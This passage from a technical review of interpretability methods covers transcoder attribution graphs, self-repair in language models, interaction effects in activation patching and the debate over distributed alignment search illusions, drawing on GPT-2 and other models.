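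Transcoders can also break up a structure that spans many inputs. On the prompt "36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues found two parallel routes in Haiku, one for the last digit and one for the approximate size of the sum. A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" works like an entry in an addition table and promotes answers ending in 5. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which is about the right size but has the wrong last digit. When asked how it added the numbers, Haiku described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

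Other researchers have evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometric operations, but the graphs contain no helix. According to the five-group report, transcoder training preserves the information in an activation but not its geometry, so a smooth curve can end up as separate table entries. Ameisen and colleagues regard the two accounts as complementary. Their interventions support separate roles for the last digit and the size, but it is much less certain that the model has distinct table entries.

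### A known mechanism, seen through features

The company Goodfire tested cross-layer transcoders on how GPT-2 completes year ranges, a behaviour with a published circuit. Its researchers drew the attribution graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next two digits should be above 11. The five-group report summarises their findings.

Some features were active only when the first year ended in a number close to 11. They suppressed numbers below 11 and promoted larger ones. Other features promoted large numbers whatever the first year was, a rule of thumb that is better than chance but often wrong. Another feature responded to odd numbers and promoted even ones, which does not help with this task.

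The transcoder therefore found relevant structure without any adjustment for the task. But its results differ from the earlier analysis, mainly because many of the features apply to such a narrow range of years. Goodfire's researchers think this narrowness probably results from the pressure for sparsity, and they note that comparing graphs for many different years could reveal a more general mechanism. The difference shows that an interpretable graph of one prompt can't be read as the model's general method, though it doesn't settle which description of the model is more accurate.

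### Open tools and automatic labels

Anthropic didn't release its transcoders for Haiku, so other researchers had to build their own. Participants in an Anthropic fellowship published the Circuit Tracer library, which produces graphs for small open models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. EleutherAI released another library, called Attribute. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, lets people generate graphs without running a model. Its users had made more than 7,000 graphs by the time of the five-group report.

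Training cross-layer transcoders still takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training one for Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100 processor for the 2-billion-parameter version and about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. Draye and colleagues' software trained one for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. Their transcoders for this model and GPT-2 reached replacement scores of about 0.8. Per-layer transcoders are easier to train, and in the five-group comparisons they did worse than cross-layer ones, but not dramatically.

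Once a graph exists, its features still have to be grouped and labeled. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates both steps. For each feature, it calculates how much each input token contributed to the feature and how much the feature contributed to each likely output, then groups features with similar profiles. A language model writes several descriptions of each group, and another model tries to predict the group's profile from each description alone. *ADAG* keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the real profile.

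They tested it on questions like the one about Dallas, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a 2024 model from Meta. Across eight groups, human and automatic descriptions had about the same average score for what activates a group (0.78 and 0.77), but the automatic ones scored higher for what it promotes (0.81 against 0.65). The automatic descriptions had an advantage because each was chosen from several candidates using the same score. Even so, the human description scored higher on the inputs to "say Austin" (0.67 against 0.44).

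The profiles also addressed a weakness of labelling features from surrounding words. In the first three layers of the Llama model, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain most of a neuron's activation. They explained less and less in later layers, so a label based on a short excerpt may miss the text that activated the feature.

Arora and colleagues built these graphs from ordinary MLP neurons, without a transcoder. They cite their earlier finding that, with a better attribution method, circuits of neurons can be about as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder features. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons were clearly less interpretable than transcoder features and that graphs of neurons captured clearly less of the computation, but they used a different attribution method. Because neurons are part of the original network, a graph made of them avoids the risk that a transcoder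 has learned a different computation. The graph still simplifies how the neurons interact, because it holds attention weights and other nonlinear steps fixed.

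## Why can an important component look unimportant?

When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers in GPT-2 small, backup heads made up for most of the lost performance. Because of such self-repair by later components, removing an important component may do little damage.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for self-repair in a larger model, a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is resample-ablated and later layers can respond.

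For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should be at least as large, because an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also damage later layers that depend on it. But when McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, for instance, attention layer 20 added much more to the answer's logit than usual, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

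Late MLP layers compensated by lowering the top answer's logit less than they normally do. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the attention and MLP responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, ablating an attention layer that adds 2.0 to the answer's logit lowers the logit by only about 0.6. The response was also predictable. At layer 23, the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in how the later layers changed. By that depth, almost all of the compensation came from the MLPs, and hardly any came from new attention heads.

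Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused the backup behaviour in GPT-2. But self-repair also occurs in Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained without dropout, so it can arise without it. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break components by accident, which would favour networks that still work when any one component fails, but they call this conjecture.

### What repairs the loss

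Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text, in models from several families. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the right token's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit. Ablating it changes its direct effect by about −0.5, but if the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

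Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens there was hardly any, and on others it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

Some of this repair involves no other head or neuron. Before the unembedding, layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a scale S that is proportional to the stream's length. If a head's output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, removing it makes the stream shorter. The new scale S′ is then smaller, and dividing by it amplifies everything that remains. When nothing else changes,

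Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

If the original logit is 15, S/S′ is 1.02 and ΔDE is −0.5, the first term is 0.3 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though the scale changed by only 2%.

In one last-layer head of Pythia-160M, a small open model, resample ablation gave a ratio above 1 on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most, and zero ablation did so on all of them. Zeroing the output of another head in that layer sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had been promoting that token. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They had to cap extreme values to calculate this average and regard it as a rough indication. In their summary they give 30% as a share of all self-repair, which is a different quantity, so the figure mainly shows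 that the effect is too large to ignore.

Another mechanism is "anti-erasure". Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often accounted for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, a 2023 model from Meta with 11,008 neurons per layer, the most active repairing neuron restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons differ between prompts. In their study of one Pythia-160M head, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairing neurons on more than 16% of the tokens.

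In newer models, layers also cancel part of each other's output when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the stream in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, these contributions had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If two such contributions are equally long, the second cancels a fifth of the first. The second layer also adjusts its correction to the size of the first layer's contribution, so ablating the first should remove part of the correction too. The paper found no such pattern in GPT-2. Much of the evidence on circuits comes from that model, which may be a poor guide to this kind of cancellation.

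A model can compensate for an ablated component without having components that serve only as backups. Rushing and Nanda consider the hypothesis that each layer improves a running guess at the next token. A later head would then do a task whenever the residual stream indicates that it has not yet been done. Consistent with this, the backup name movers also copy names on some ordinary text without any ablation. But induction heads and previous token heads do not seem to have such replacements, so the hypothesis cannot apply to every component.

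Rushing and Nanda think circuit analysis can still work when repair is imperfect, because a few components matter far more than the rest and will stand out even after losing part of their measured effect. The analysis is more likely to miss components near the cut-off and components on narrow tasks where the repair is complete.

### Two rocks and one bottle

Philosophers have long discussed causes whose removal makes no difference to the effect. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies two of their categories, overdetermination and preemption, to neural networks. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it, the breakage is overdetermined. The bottle would still have broken without one of the rocks. If Suzy's rock hits first and breaks the bottle, her throw preempts Billy's. Her rock alone caused the breakage,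 but his would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown.

Two neurons overdetermine a result if each alone can drive a third neuron to its maximum. Backup heads are a case of preemption, since they contribute little until the name mover heads are removed.

Mueller argues that preemption is easier to handle than overdetermination, because a researcher can ablate the component already found and look for others that then begin to matter. With overdetermined causes, no single ablation gives a starting point. He also writes that simple ablation would find the preempting cause and miss only its backup, but that holds only if the backup is incomplete. If the backup fully replaces the cause, the bottle still breaks without Suzy's throw, and the ablation detects neither cause.

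In 2024, Mueller knew of no clear case of strict overdetermination in a large language model. Components usually add to each other's effects, and each keeps a measurable share. Partial redundancy is easier to find. In 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated early MLP layers of GPT-2 small on prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". They measured the average logit of the valid endings minus that of the invalid ones. Ablating MLP 1 lowered this difference by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of 0.891. Each layer partly compensates for the loss of the other, so the separate scores understate their combined effect.

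A component can also affect an intermediate step without changing the answer. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. The boulder made him duck and ducking saved him, but he would also have survived without the boulder. Mueller found a similar gap in a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, where nothing led into a feature for "the next number". When he searched again with that feature's activation as the target, instead of the model's output, he found features for individual numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences, which explain how the model builds the "next number" feature. But including every such local dependency would soon make the graph too large to read.

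### Splitting a patching effect in two

Noising and denoising can give completely different results, as with the OR and AND gates. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive an exact expression for the difference. Let a be the clean prompt and a′ the corrupted one, and let M(a) and M(a′) be the activations of a component M on each. Let Y(a) and Y(a′) be the output measure, such as the logit difference, in the unpatched runs. Noising the component gives Y(a, M(a′)), and denoising it gives Y(a′, M(a)).

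They call the denoising effect the pure indirect effect:

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

They call the noising effect the natural indirect effect:

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

Subtracting the first from the second leaves the interaction effect:

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

so that NIE = PIE + INT. The interaction is the amount by which the component's effect changes when the rest of the model switches from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. These are the values for one input of each gate, with a third case in which the output is the average of the two inputs:

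| | Y(a) | Y(a′, M(a)) | Y(a, M(a′)) | Y(a′) | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The PIE, which denoising measures, is a component's effect when everything around it is corrupted, and the NIE is its effect when everything around it is clean. Both depend on the component's surroundings, despite the word "pure". The names are also a convention, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that Judea Pearl, who introduced the natural indirect effect in 2001, used that name for the quantity they call pure.

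### Why every component can interact

A patch changes what one component adds to the residual stream. The rest of the stream, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the bypass, travels past the component and reaches the later layers unchanged. Every head and MLP has a bypass, and the later layers receive the sum of the component's output and the bypass. If they respond nonlinearly to that sum, the component's effect can depend on what the bypass carries.

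Attention gives a simple example, because a head multiplies queries by keys. Suppose the component sets a query q, the bypass sets a key k, and the output is their product. On the clean prompt q = 2 and k = 3, and on the corrupted prompt both equal 1. The four runs then give:

- Y(a) = 2 × 3 = 6
- Y(a′, M(a)) = 2 × 1 = 2
- Y(a, M(a′)) = 1 × 3 = 3
- Y(a′) = 1 × 1 = 1

Denoising measures an effect of 1 and noising an effect of 3. The interaction is 2, which is the change in q (1) multiplied by the change in k (2). The general formula has the same form:

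INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B is the change in the bypass. The matrix H̄ contains the second derivatives of the output measure with respect to the stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. It measures how curved the model's response is in that region.

The interaction is zero if the component or the bypass has the same value on both prompts. It is also zero if the later layers respond to the two changes additively, as they do when they are linear over that region. When the prompts are similar, both changes are small, so the interaction is usually small too. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the activations of six GPT-2 heads from their clean to their corrupted values, the size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to how far they had been moved.

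### The indirect object circuit, measured again

Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small in both directions. They used 1,000 Mary-type sentences, each paired with a sentence from the same template that has three unrelated names, none repeated. The table shows some of the heads in the published circuit, with each head's effect on the logit difference and its rank among all 144, from most helpful (1) to most harmful.

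| Head | Group | PIE (denoising) | INT | NIE (noising) | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
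| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Head 9.9 has the largest pure effect in the model, but noising it reduces the logit difference by only 0.294 because the interaction cancels most of that effect. For head 9.6, the interaction is larger than the pure effect, so the head ranks as the third most harmful when measured by noising alone, even though it copies the right name into the answer.

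The backup heads show the same pattern. The four that behave like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising. Keeping the 26 highest-ranked heads by noising would still include three of the four, so the misranking is most serious for 9.0 and, among the primary name movers, for 9.6.

Denoising has the opposite weakness. It assigns almost no importance to the nine previous token, duplicate token and induction heads. Only head 5.5 is in its top 26, whereas noising includes all nine. This is probably because these heads help the model choose between names that are already in the prompt. The corrupted sentence does not contain "Mary", so later heads cannot copy that name even when denoising restores the signal about which name is repeated.

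Relying on either direction alone would therefore distort the published circuit. The averages also hide large differences between sentences. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect was larger than its mean.

### Losing more by ablating less

Interaction also occurs between groups of ablated components. For two groups A and B, Vaidyanathan and colleagues write

effect of ablating both = effect of A + effect of B + cross-interaction

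The cross-interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 for the two inputs of the OR gate and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for those of the AND gate. A single component's interaction has the opposite sign in each case.

They applied this to the 26 heads of the circuit and the 118 heads outside it. Ablating the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75. The usual difference is about 3.5, so the wrong name then had the higher logit. Ablating all 144 heads lowered the difference by only 3.68, and on 860 of the 1,000 sentences it lowered the difference less than ablating the circuit alone.

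Ablating every head should lower the logit difference by about 3.7. Only attention moves information between positions, so nothing about the original names reaches the last word, and the model gives the output it would give on the corrupted sentence. Surprisingly, ablating only the circuit lowers the logit difference more, by 4.75. Ablating only the heads outside the circuit lowers it by 1.44, so these heads help in the intact model. But once the circuit is ablated, ablating them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08 (a cross-interaction of −2.52), so they push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit is missing.

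Smaller groups showed how some heads depend on each other. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of the nine earlier heads had a negative cross-interaction, as expected when one head uses the other's output. Head 10.7 normally lowers the logit difference but raises it by 0.27 when the name movers are ablated, which confirms an observation from the original study.

The results for the backup heads are mixed. A head that replaces the name movers should have a larger effect once they are gone. For three of the four that resemble name movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10), the effect changed by at most 0.02. The effect of head 10.2, which Wang and colleagues had described as copying both names equally, rose from 0.05 to 0.31. A negative interaction is therefore poor evidence that a head is a backup for any particular group, and the label "backup name mover" looks less well supported than when Wang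 and colleagues introduced it.

### The corrupted prompt changes the ranking

How much the two directions disagree depends on the prompt pair. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two rankings of all heads with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings agree exactly. On the Mary sentences in GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted sentence swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. For subject–verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt only changes one word between singular and plural, the correlation was 0.996. The disagreement also occurs in a larger model, GPT-2 medium, where the correlation with unrelated names fell to 0.15.

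Similar prompts make the noising and denoising rankings agree, but they can also hide part of the mechanism, so agreement doesn't guarantee that the ranking is complete. When the names are swapped, none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26 under noising, not even head 5.5, which ranks second when the names are unrelated. A swapped sentence still repeats a name, so these heads may send much the same signal on both prompts.

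Compiled transformers, like the two on which Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC, are useful for checking search methods because their circuits are known, but they mostly lack interaction. Tracr, the tool that compiles them, stores each program variable in its own set of directions, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so the effects of a component and its bypass usually add up. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component and input pair they tested. In the other 30, the interaction was still zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output. A search method can therefore recover every compiled circuit and still fail on a trained model, where a component's effect depends on the others.

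### When patching and deletion disagree

Two interventions can lead to different conclusions about the same component, even when components don't interact. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for an idealised model whose decision depends on the sign of a summed score. Each component i adds βᵢαᵢ(x) to the score, where αᵢ(x) is its activation on input x and βᵢ is a fixed weight, and the rest of the model adds a further term. The setup uses two inputs, a donor D and a receiver R.

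Patching component i from D into R changes the score by βᵢ(αᵢ(D) − αᵢ(R)). Deleting the component by editing its weights changes the score by −βᵢαᵢ(R). The patching effect depends on how much the component's level differs between the two inputs, and the deletion effect depends on its level on R alone, so either can be large when the other is small.

Suppose the score is the sum of two components' activations, both equal to 1 on the donor and −0.5 on the receiver. The scores are then 2 and −1, and the model gives opposite answers. Patching either component into the receiver raises its score to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and flips the answer. Deleting either one from the receiver leaves a score of −0.5, so the answer stays the same. Each component can therefore change the decision on its own, even though neither is necessary to maintain it. Khemais points out that this looks just like self-repair, although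 no repair takes place.

Patching and deletion can also disagree in the opposite direction. A component that contributes −2 to the receiver's score on both inputs has no effect when patched, but deleting it raises the score from −1 to 1.

The theorem compares editing weights with replacing activations, and the two disagree because the replacement value is zero in the first case and the donor's activation in the second. The choice between weights and activations does not itself cause the disagreement, since Khemais also proves that deleting part of one component's output gives exactly the same result either way. An ablation that uses another prompt's activation is itself a patch and measures a contrast.

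In small transformers trained on artificial tasks, the idealised model predicted the effects of ablations less accurately when components interacted more, with a rank correlation of −0.83 over 39 ablations. A threshold appeared to separate good from bad predictions in the first 14 ablations, but it did not hold in the next 25, and Khemais withdrew that claim.

### What the remedies cost

As simple precautions, Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream most, or holding the normalisation factor at its original value during an ablation. Holding it fixed prevents the repair caused by rescaling, but heads and neurons can still compensate.

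Patching in both directions takes about twice as many runs as patching in one. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, that means 288 patched runs per prompt pair instead of 144, plus the two unpatched runs. Subtracting one direction's effect from the other's gives the interaction. Using both directions detects components that either direction alone would miss, which is why Heimersheim and Nanda and later Mueller recommended it. For cases without matched prompts, Mueller recommends also activating components strongly on inputs where they are normally inactive. These methods still test one component at a time.

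Finding components that compensate for each other requires ablating them together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three. Larger models have many more heads, and features can number in the millions. Wang and colleagues avoided a full search by ablating whole groups of heads, which requires knowing what the heads do first. A greedy search tests far fewer combinations but can miss a pair if neither component has an effect when ablated alone.

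Mueller objects to accepting some missed components in order to keep the search manageable, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. If they do, researchers would keep overlooking the same kinds of mechanism.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest treating the interaction as information instead of removing it. In the Mary circuit, its sign and size partly follow the published groups. It is negative for the name movers and positive for the heads that supply them with information. They could recognise this pattern because earlier work had established the groups. In a model whose components have less distinct functions, one interaction score would mix many relationships. Even in GPT-2, the score can be close to zero for the heads that matter most for redundancy. Head 11.2 has an interaction of only 0.002, too small for anyone to select it for a closer look,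 but ablating the name movers changes its effect from −0.36 to +0.24, the largest change among the eight backup heads.

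## Can an intervention succeed through a mechanism the network does not use?

Self-repair and interaction mostly cause researchers to overlook components that matter. An intervention can also mislead in the opposite way, by changing the output exactly as predicted but through a route that the network never uses by itself. This can happen because resample ablation and activation patching insert a value that the component takes on one prompt while the rest of the network is processing another. The resulting combination of activations may be off-distribution, meaning that the network does not produce it on natural inputs.

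### Mixing two natural activations

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a simple geometric example. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and every natural activation for some class of inputs lies within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Patching the first neuron's value from the first input into the second gives (1, 1). This point lies √2 ≈ 1.41 from the origin, so no input in the class produces it naturally, even though each neuron's value does occur naturally.

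Many patches stay inside the natural region. Mixing (0.6, 0.3) with (0.2, 0.5), for example, gives (0.6, 0.5), which is 0.78 from the origin. But Grant and colleagues prove that among convex shapes (those without dents or holes), only a box with sides parallel to the axes contains every possible mixture of its points. In such a box, one neuron's value doesn't limit the others. Neurons in a trained network often vary together, so enough patches will produce an unnatural combination.

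To see whether this happens in practice, Grant and colleagues tested three methods on language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One adds the average difference between two groups of activations (mean-difference patching), one replaces an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, and one patches a learned set of directions. For each method, they measured the earth mover's distance, which is how far the altered activations would have to move, on average, to match a set of natural ones. In all three cases, it was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. Strong steering may move activations even further. Grant and colleagues point out that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied some feature activations by up to 15.

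### When an unnatural activation matters

A result can be right even if the intervention moves activations far from those that occur naturally. Grant and colleagues call such a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect the computation the researcher's claim is about. In the simplest case, the next weight matrix W cancels the change δ to an activation h, so that Wδ = 0 and W(h + δ) = Wh. A divergence can also be harmless when later layers use only the sign of a value. Replacing 5 with 2 may then create a combination of values that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same.

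A divergence can be pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention. In their example, a network has three hidden units and chooses class A if the units' outputs add up to more than zero. One of the units computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The natural activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit outputs 0 on all four. The mean difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit then outputs 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The other two units stay at zero, so the network outputs A solely because of a unit that no natural A input activates.

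Adding the same vector to the second B activation also produces the answer A, but through a unit that one of the natural A inputs also uses. The same intervention can therefore succeed through different mechanisms on different inputs.

As a control, Grant and colleagues move the altered activation to the nearest point between the two natural A activations. The network then stops answering A, and they take this as confirmation that the unnatural part of the activation caused that answer. However, the nearest point is the average of the two A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which this network does not classify as A. The control could therefore make a sound intervention look unsound.

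A hidden pathway can also have effects that the test prompts don't reveal. In an extended version of the example, a signal from the context can push the answer to a third class, C. On natural activations, the signal has to exceed 1.25 to do this. After the intervention, the extra 0.5 in the hidden unit lowers this threshold to 0.75. An experiment that only used contexts with signals below 0.75 would show the expected answer A every time.

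Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being tested. A hidden pathway undermines the claim that the model itself uses a direction, but not the claim that the direction can control the model's answer.

### Searching for a direction

Subspace patching is the form of steering that uses an activation from another prompt (the source) to set how far to move the target activation. It moves the target only along a chosen unit vector, by the source's projection onto that vector minus the target's. This can capture a property that the network spreads over many neurons, which patching one neuron at a time would miss. But an activation space has infinitely many directions, so researchers need a way to choose one.

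Atticus Geiger and colleagues proposed distributed alignment search (DAS) for this in 2023. It works as follows:

1. Write down a simple algorithm that the model might follow, with a variable such as "the repeated name comes first".
2. For each pair of prompts, work out what the algorithm would answer if this variable had its value from the source prompt and everything else came from the target prompt.
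3. Freeze the model's weights and use gradient descent to find the direction, or set of directions, for which patching produces that answer.
4. Repeat the patching on new pairs. The share of answers that match the algorithm's is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

The training in step 3 rewards only the final answer, so it will find any direction that changes the answer, whether or not the network normally uses that direction. This is true even of the standard version, which only rotates the activation space. More flexible maps have a further problem, because they can fit almost any algorithm to a network.

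### Two useless parts that work together

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how such a direction can arise. Their smallest example has one input x and three hidden units, (x, 0, x). The output is

y = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

so the network simply returns x. The first unit varies with the input, but the output ignores it. The second unit could affect the output, but it is always 0. Only the third unit carries the signal.

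Take a target input of −1 and a source input of +1. These are the results of patching different parts of the hidden state:

| Patch | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| first unit | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| second unit | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| first and second units | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| diagonal of the first and second units | (0, 1, −1) | +1 |
| third unit | (−1, 0, 1) | +1 |

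The diagonal is the direction (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The source activation (1, 0, 1) has a projection of 1/√2 onto it, and the target activation (−1, 0, −1) has one of −1/√2, a difference of √2. Patching therefore adds √2 times the diagonal, or (1, 1, 0), to the target activation. The second unit, which is 0 on every input considered when nothing is patched, rises to 1, and the output becomes 2 × 1 − 1 = +1.

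This patch produces exactly the same output as patching the third unit. The first unit differs between the two inputs, and patching along the diagonal transfers that difference to the second unit, which can change the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first unit causally disconnected and the second dormant. A sign of this is that patching one direction within the two units changes the output, although patching both units completely does not.

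### A dormant pathway in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the Mary sentences. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and the name movers use it from layer 9 onwards. MLP layer 8 lies between them, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it. The layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activations have no effect on its output. The activations can still vary with the prompt along these dimensions.

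They trained one DAS direction on this MLP layer's neurons and another on the residual stream just after the layer. The prompts in each pair differed only in the order of the first two names, and a successful patch would make the model answer "John" instead of "Mary". The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed on new sentences. A value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

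| Patch at the last position | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons: all | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP neurons: DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP neurons: only the part that affects the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream: all | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream: DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: only the part that the name movers' queries use | 127.5% | 63.1% |

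Patching along the MLP direction removes almost half of the logit difference, but most of this effect disappears when the patch leaves out the part of the direction that the layer's output matrix cancels. Patching all the neurons slightly strengthens the right answer. In the residual stream, the equivalents of all three patches work.

Independent evidence also supports the residual-stream direction. It has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. A dormant pathway is less likely here because everything that earlier layers have added at that position passes through the residual stream, so nothing can bypass the patch.

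Makelov and colleagues also found directions in the MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL that changed a fact, for instance from "Paris" to "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower. The effect again disappeared when they removed the disconnected part or patched the whole layer. They showed that a similar one-direction intervention closely approximates many ROME edits, which rewrite one MLP matrix to change a fact. Without the disconnected part, these interventions hardly raised the new answer's probability. An edit could therefore work through a dormant pathway in a layer unrelated to the fact. This would explain why Hase and colleagues found that ROME succeeds in so many layers.

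### Is it an illusion?

Several of the researchers who developed DAS object to the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) agree that such directions are common in MLP layers. Natural activations usually vary along some directions that later weights ignore, and these researchers see no reason why a genuine representation should exclude those directions. They regard the results as facts about the network's geometry.

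They support this by applying the test for an illusion to the third unit of the toy network, which does carry the signal. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so only a direction's component along (0, 2, 1) affects the output. The third unit's direction is (0, 0, 1), and its component is (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a target of 1 and a source of 5, patching the whole direction raises the output from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues calculate that patching only the component raises it to 1.8, a fifth of that increase, so the test would reject a genuine direction.

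The calculation leaves the vector at length 0.45, but subspace patching requires length 1. Rescaling the vector changes the output to 5, and the third unit passes the test. Wu and colleagues mistakenly expect rescaling to increase the discrepancy. Their broader point still holds, because the diagonal has a relevant part in the same direction and also passes. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this network.

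The first two units of the toy network hold (x, 0), which can also be described as the sum of (x/2, x/2) and (x/2, −x/2). The first of these adds x to the output and the second subtracts x, so the network computes x − x + x. In this description, the diagonal holds a real copy of the input, which another copy normally cancels. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this and accept that the labels in their toy example are arbitrary. They find it implausible for real models, because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair of copies. They also replaced the MLP weights in GPT-2 with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so finding a useful direction is no evidence that training put it there.

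The objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues would count as finding nothing. They report accuracies of around 85% in their earlier work on another model. They also show that the logit difference can exaggerate an effect. If a patch lowers the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about half of the logit difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues defended the measure in their original paper because circuits often spread a signal over several components, and three components with an effect of this size would be enough to flip the answer.

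The main problem with the factual directions is that Makelov and colleagues trained each one on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it may just insert the answer it was trained to produce.

The two groups largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated DAS on the Mary sentences, it reached an accuracy of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP neurons. There is good evidence that GPT-2 doesn't normally use the MLP direction, but a researcher who required an intervention to flip most answers would have already rejected that direction.

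### Planting a pathway on purpose

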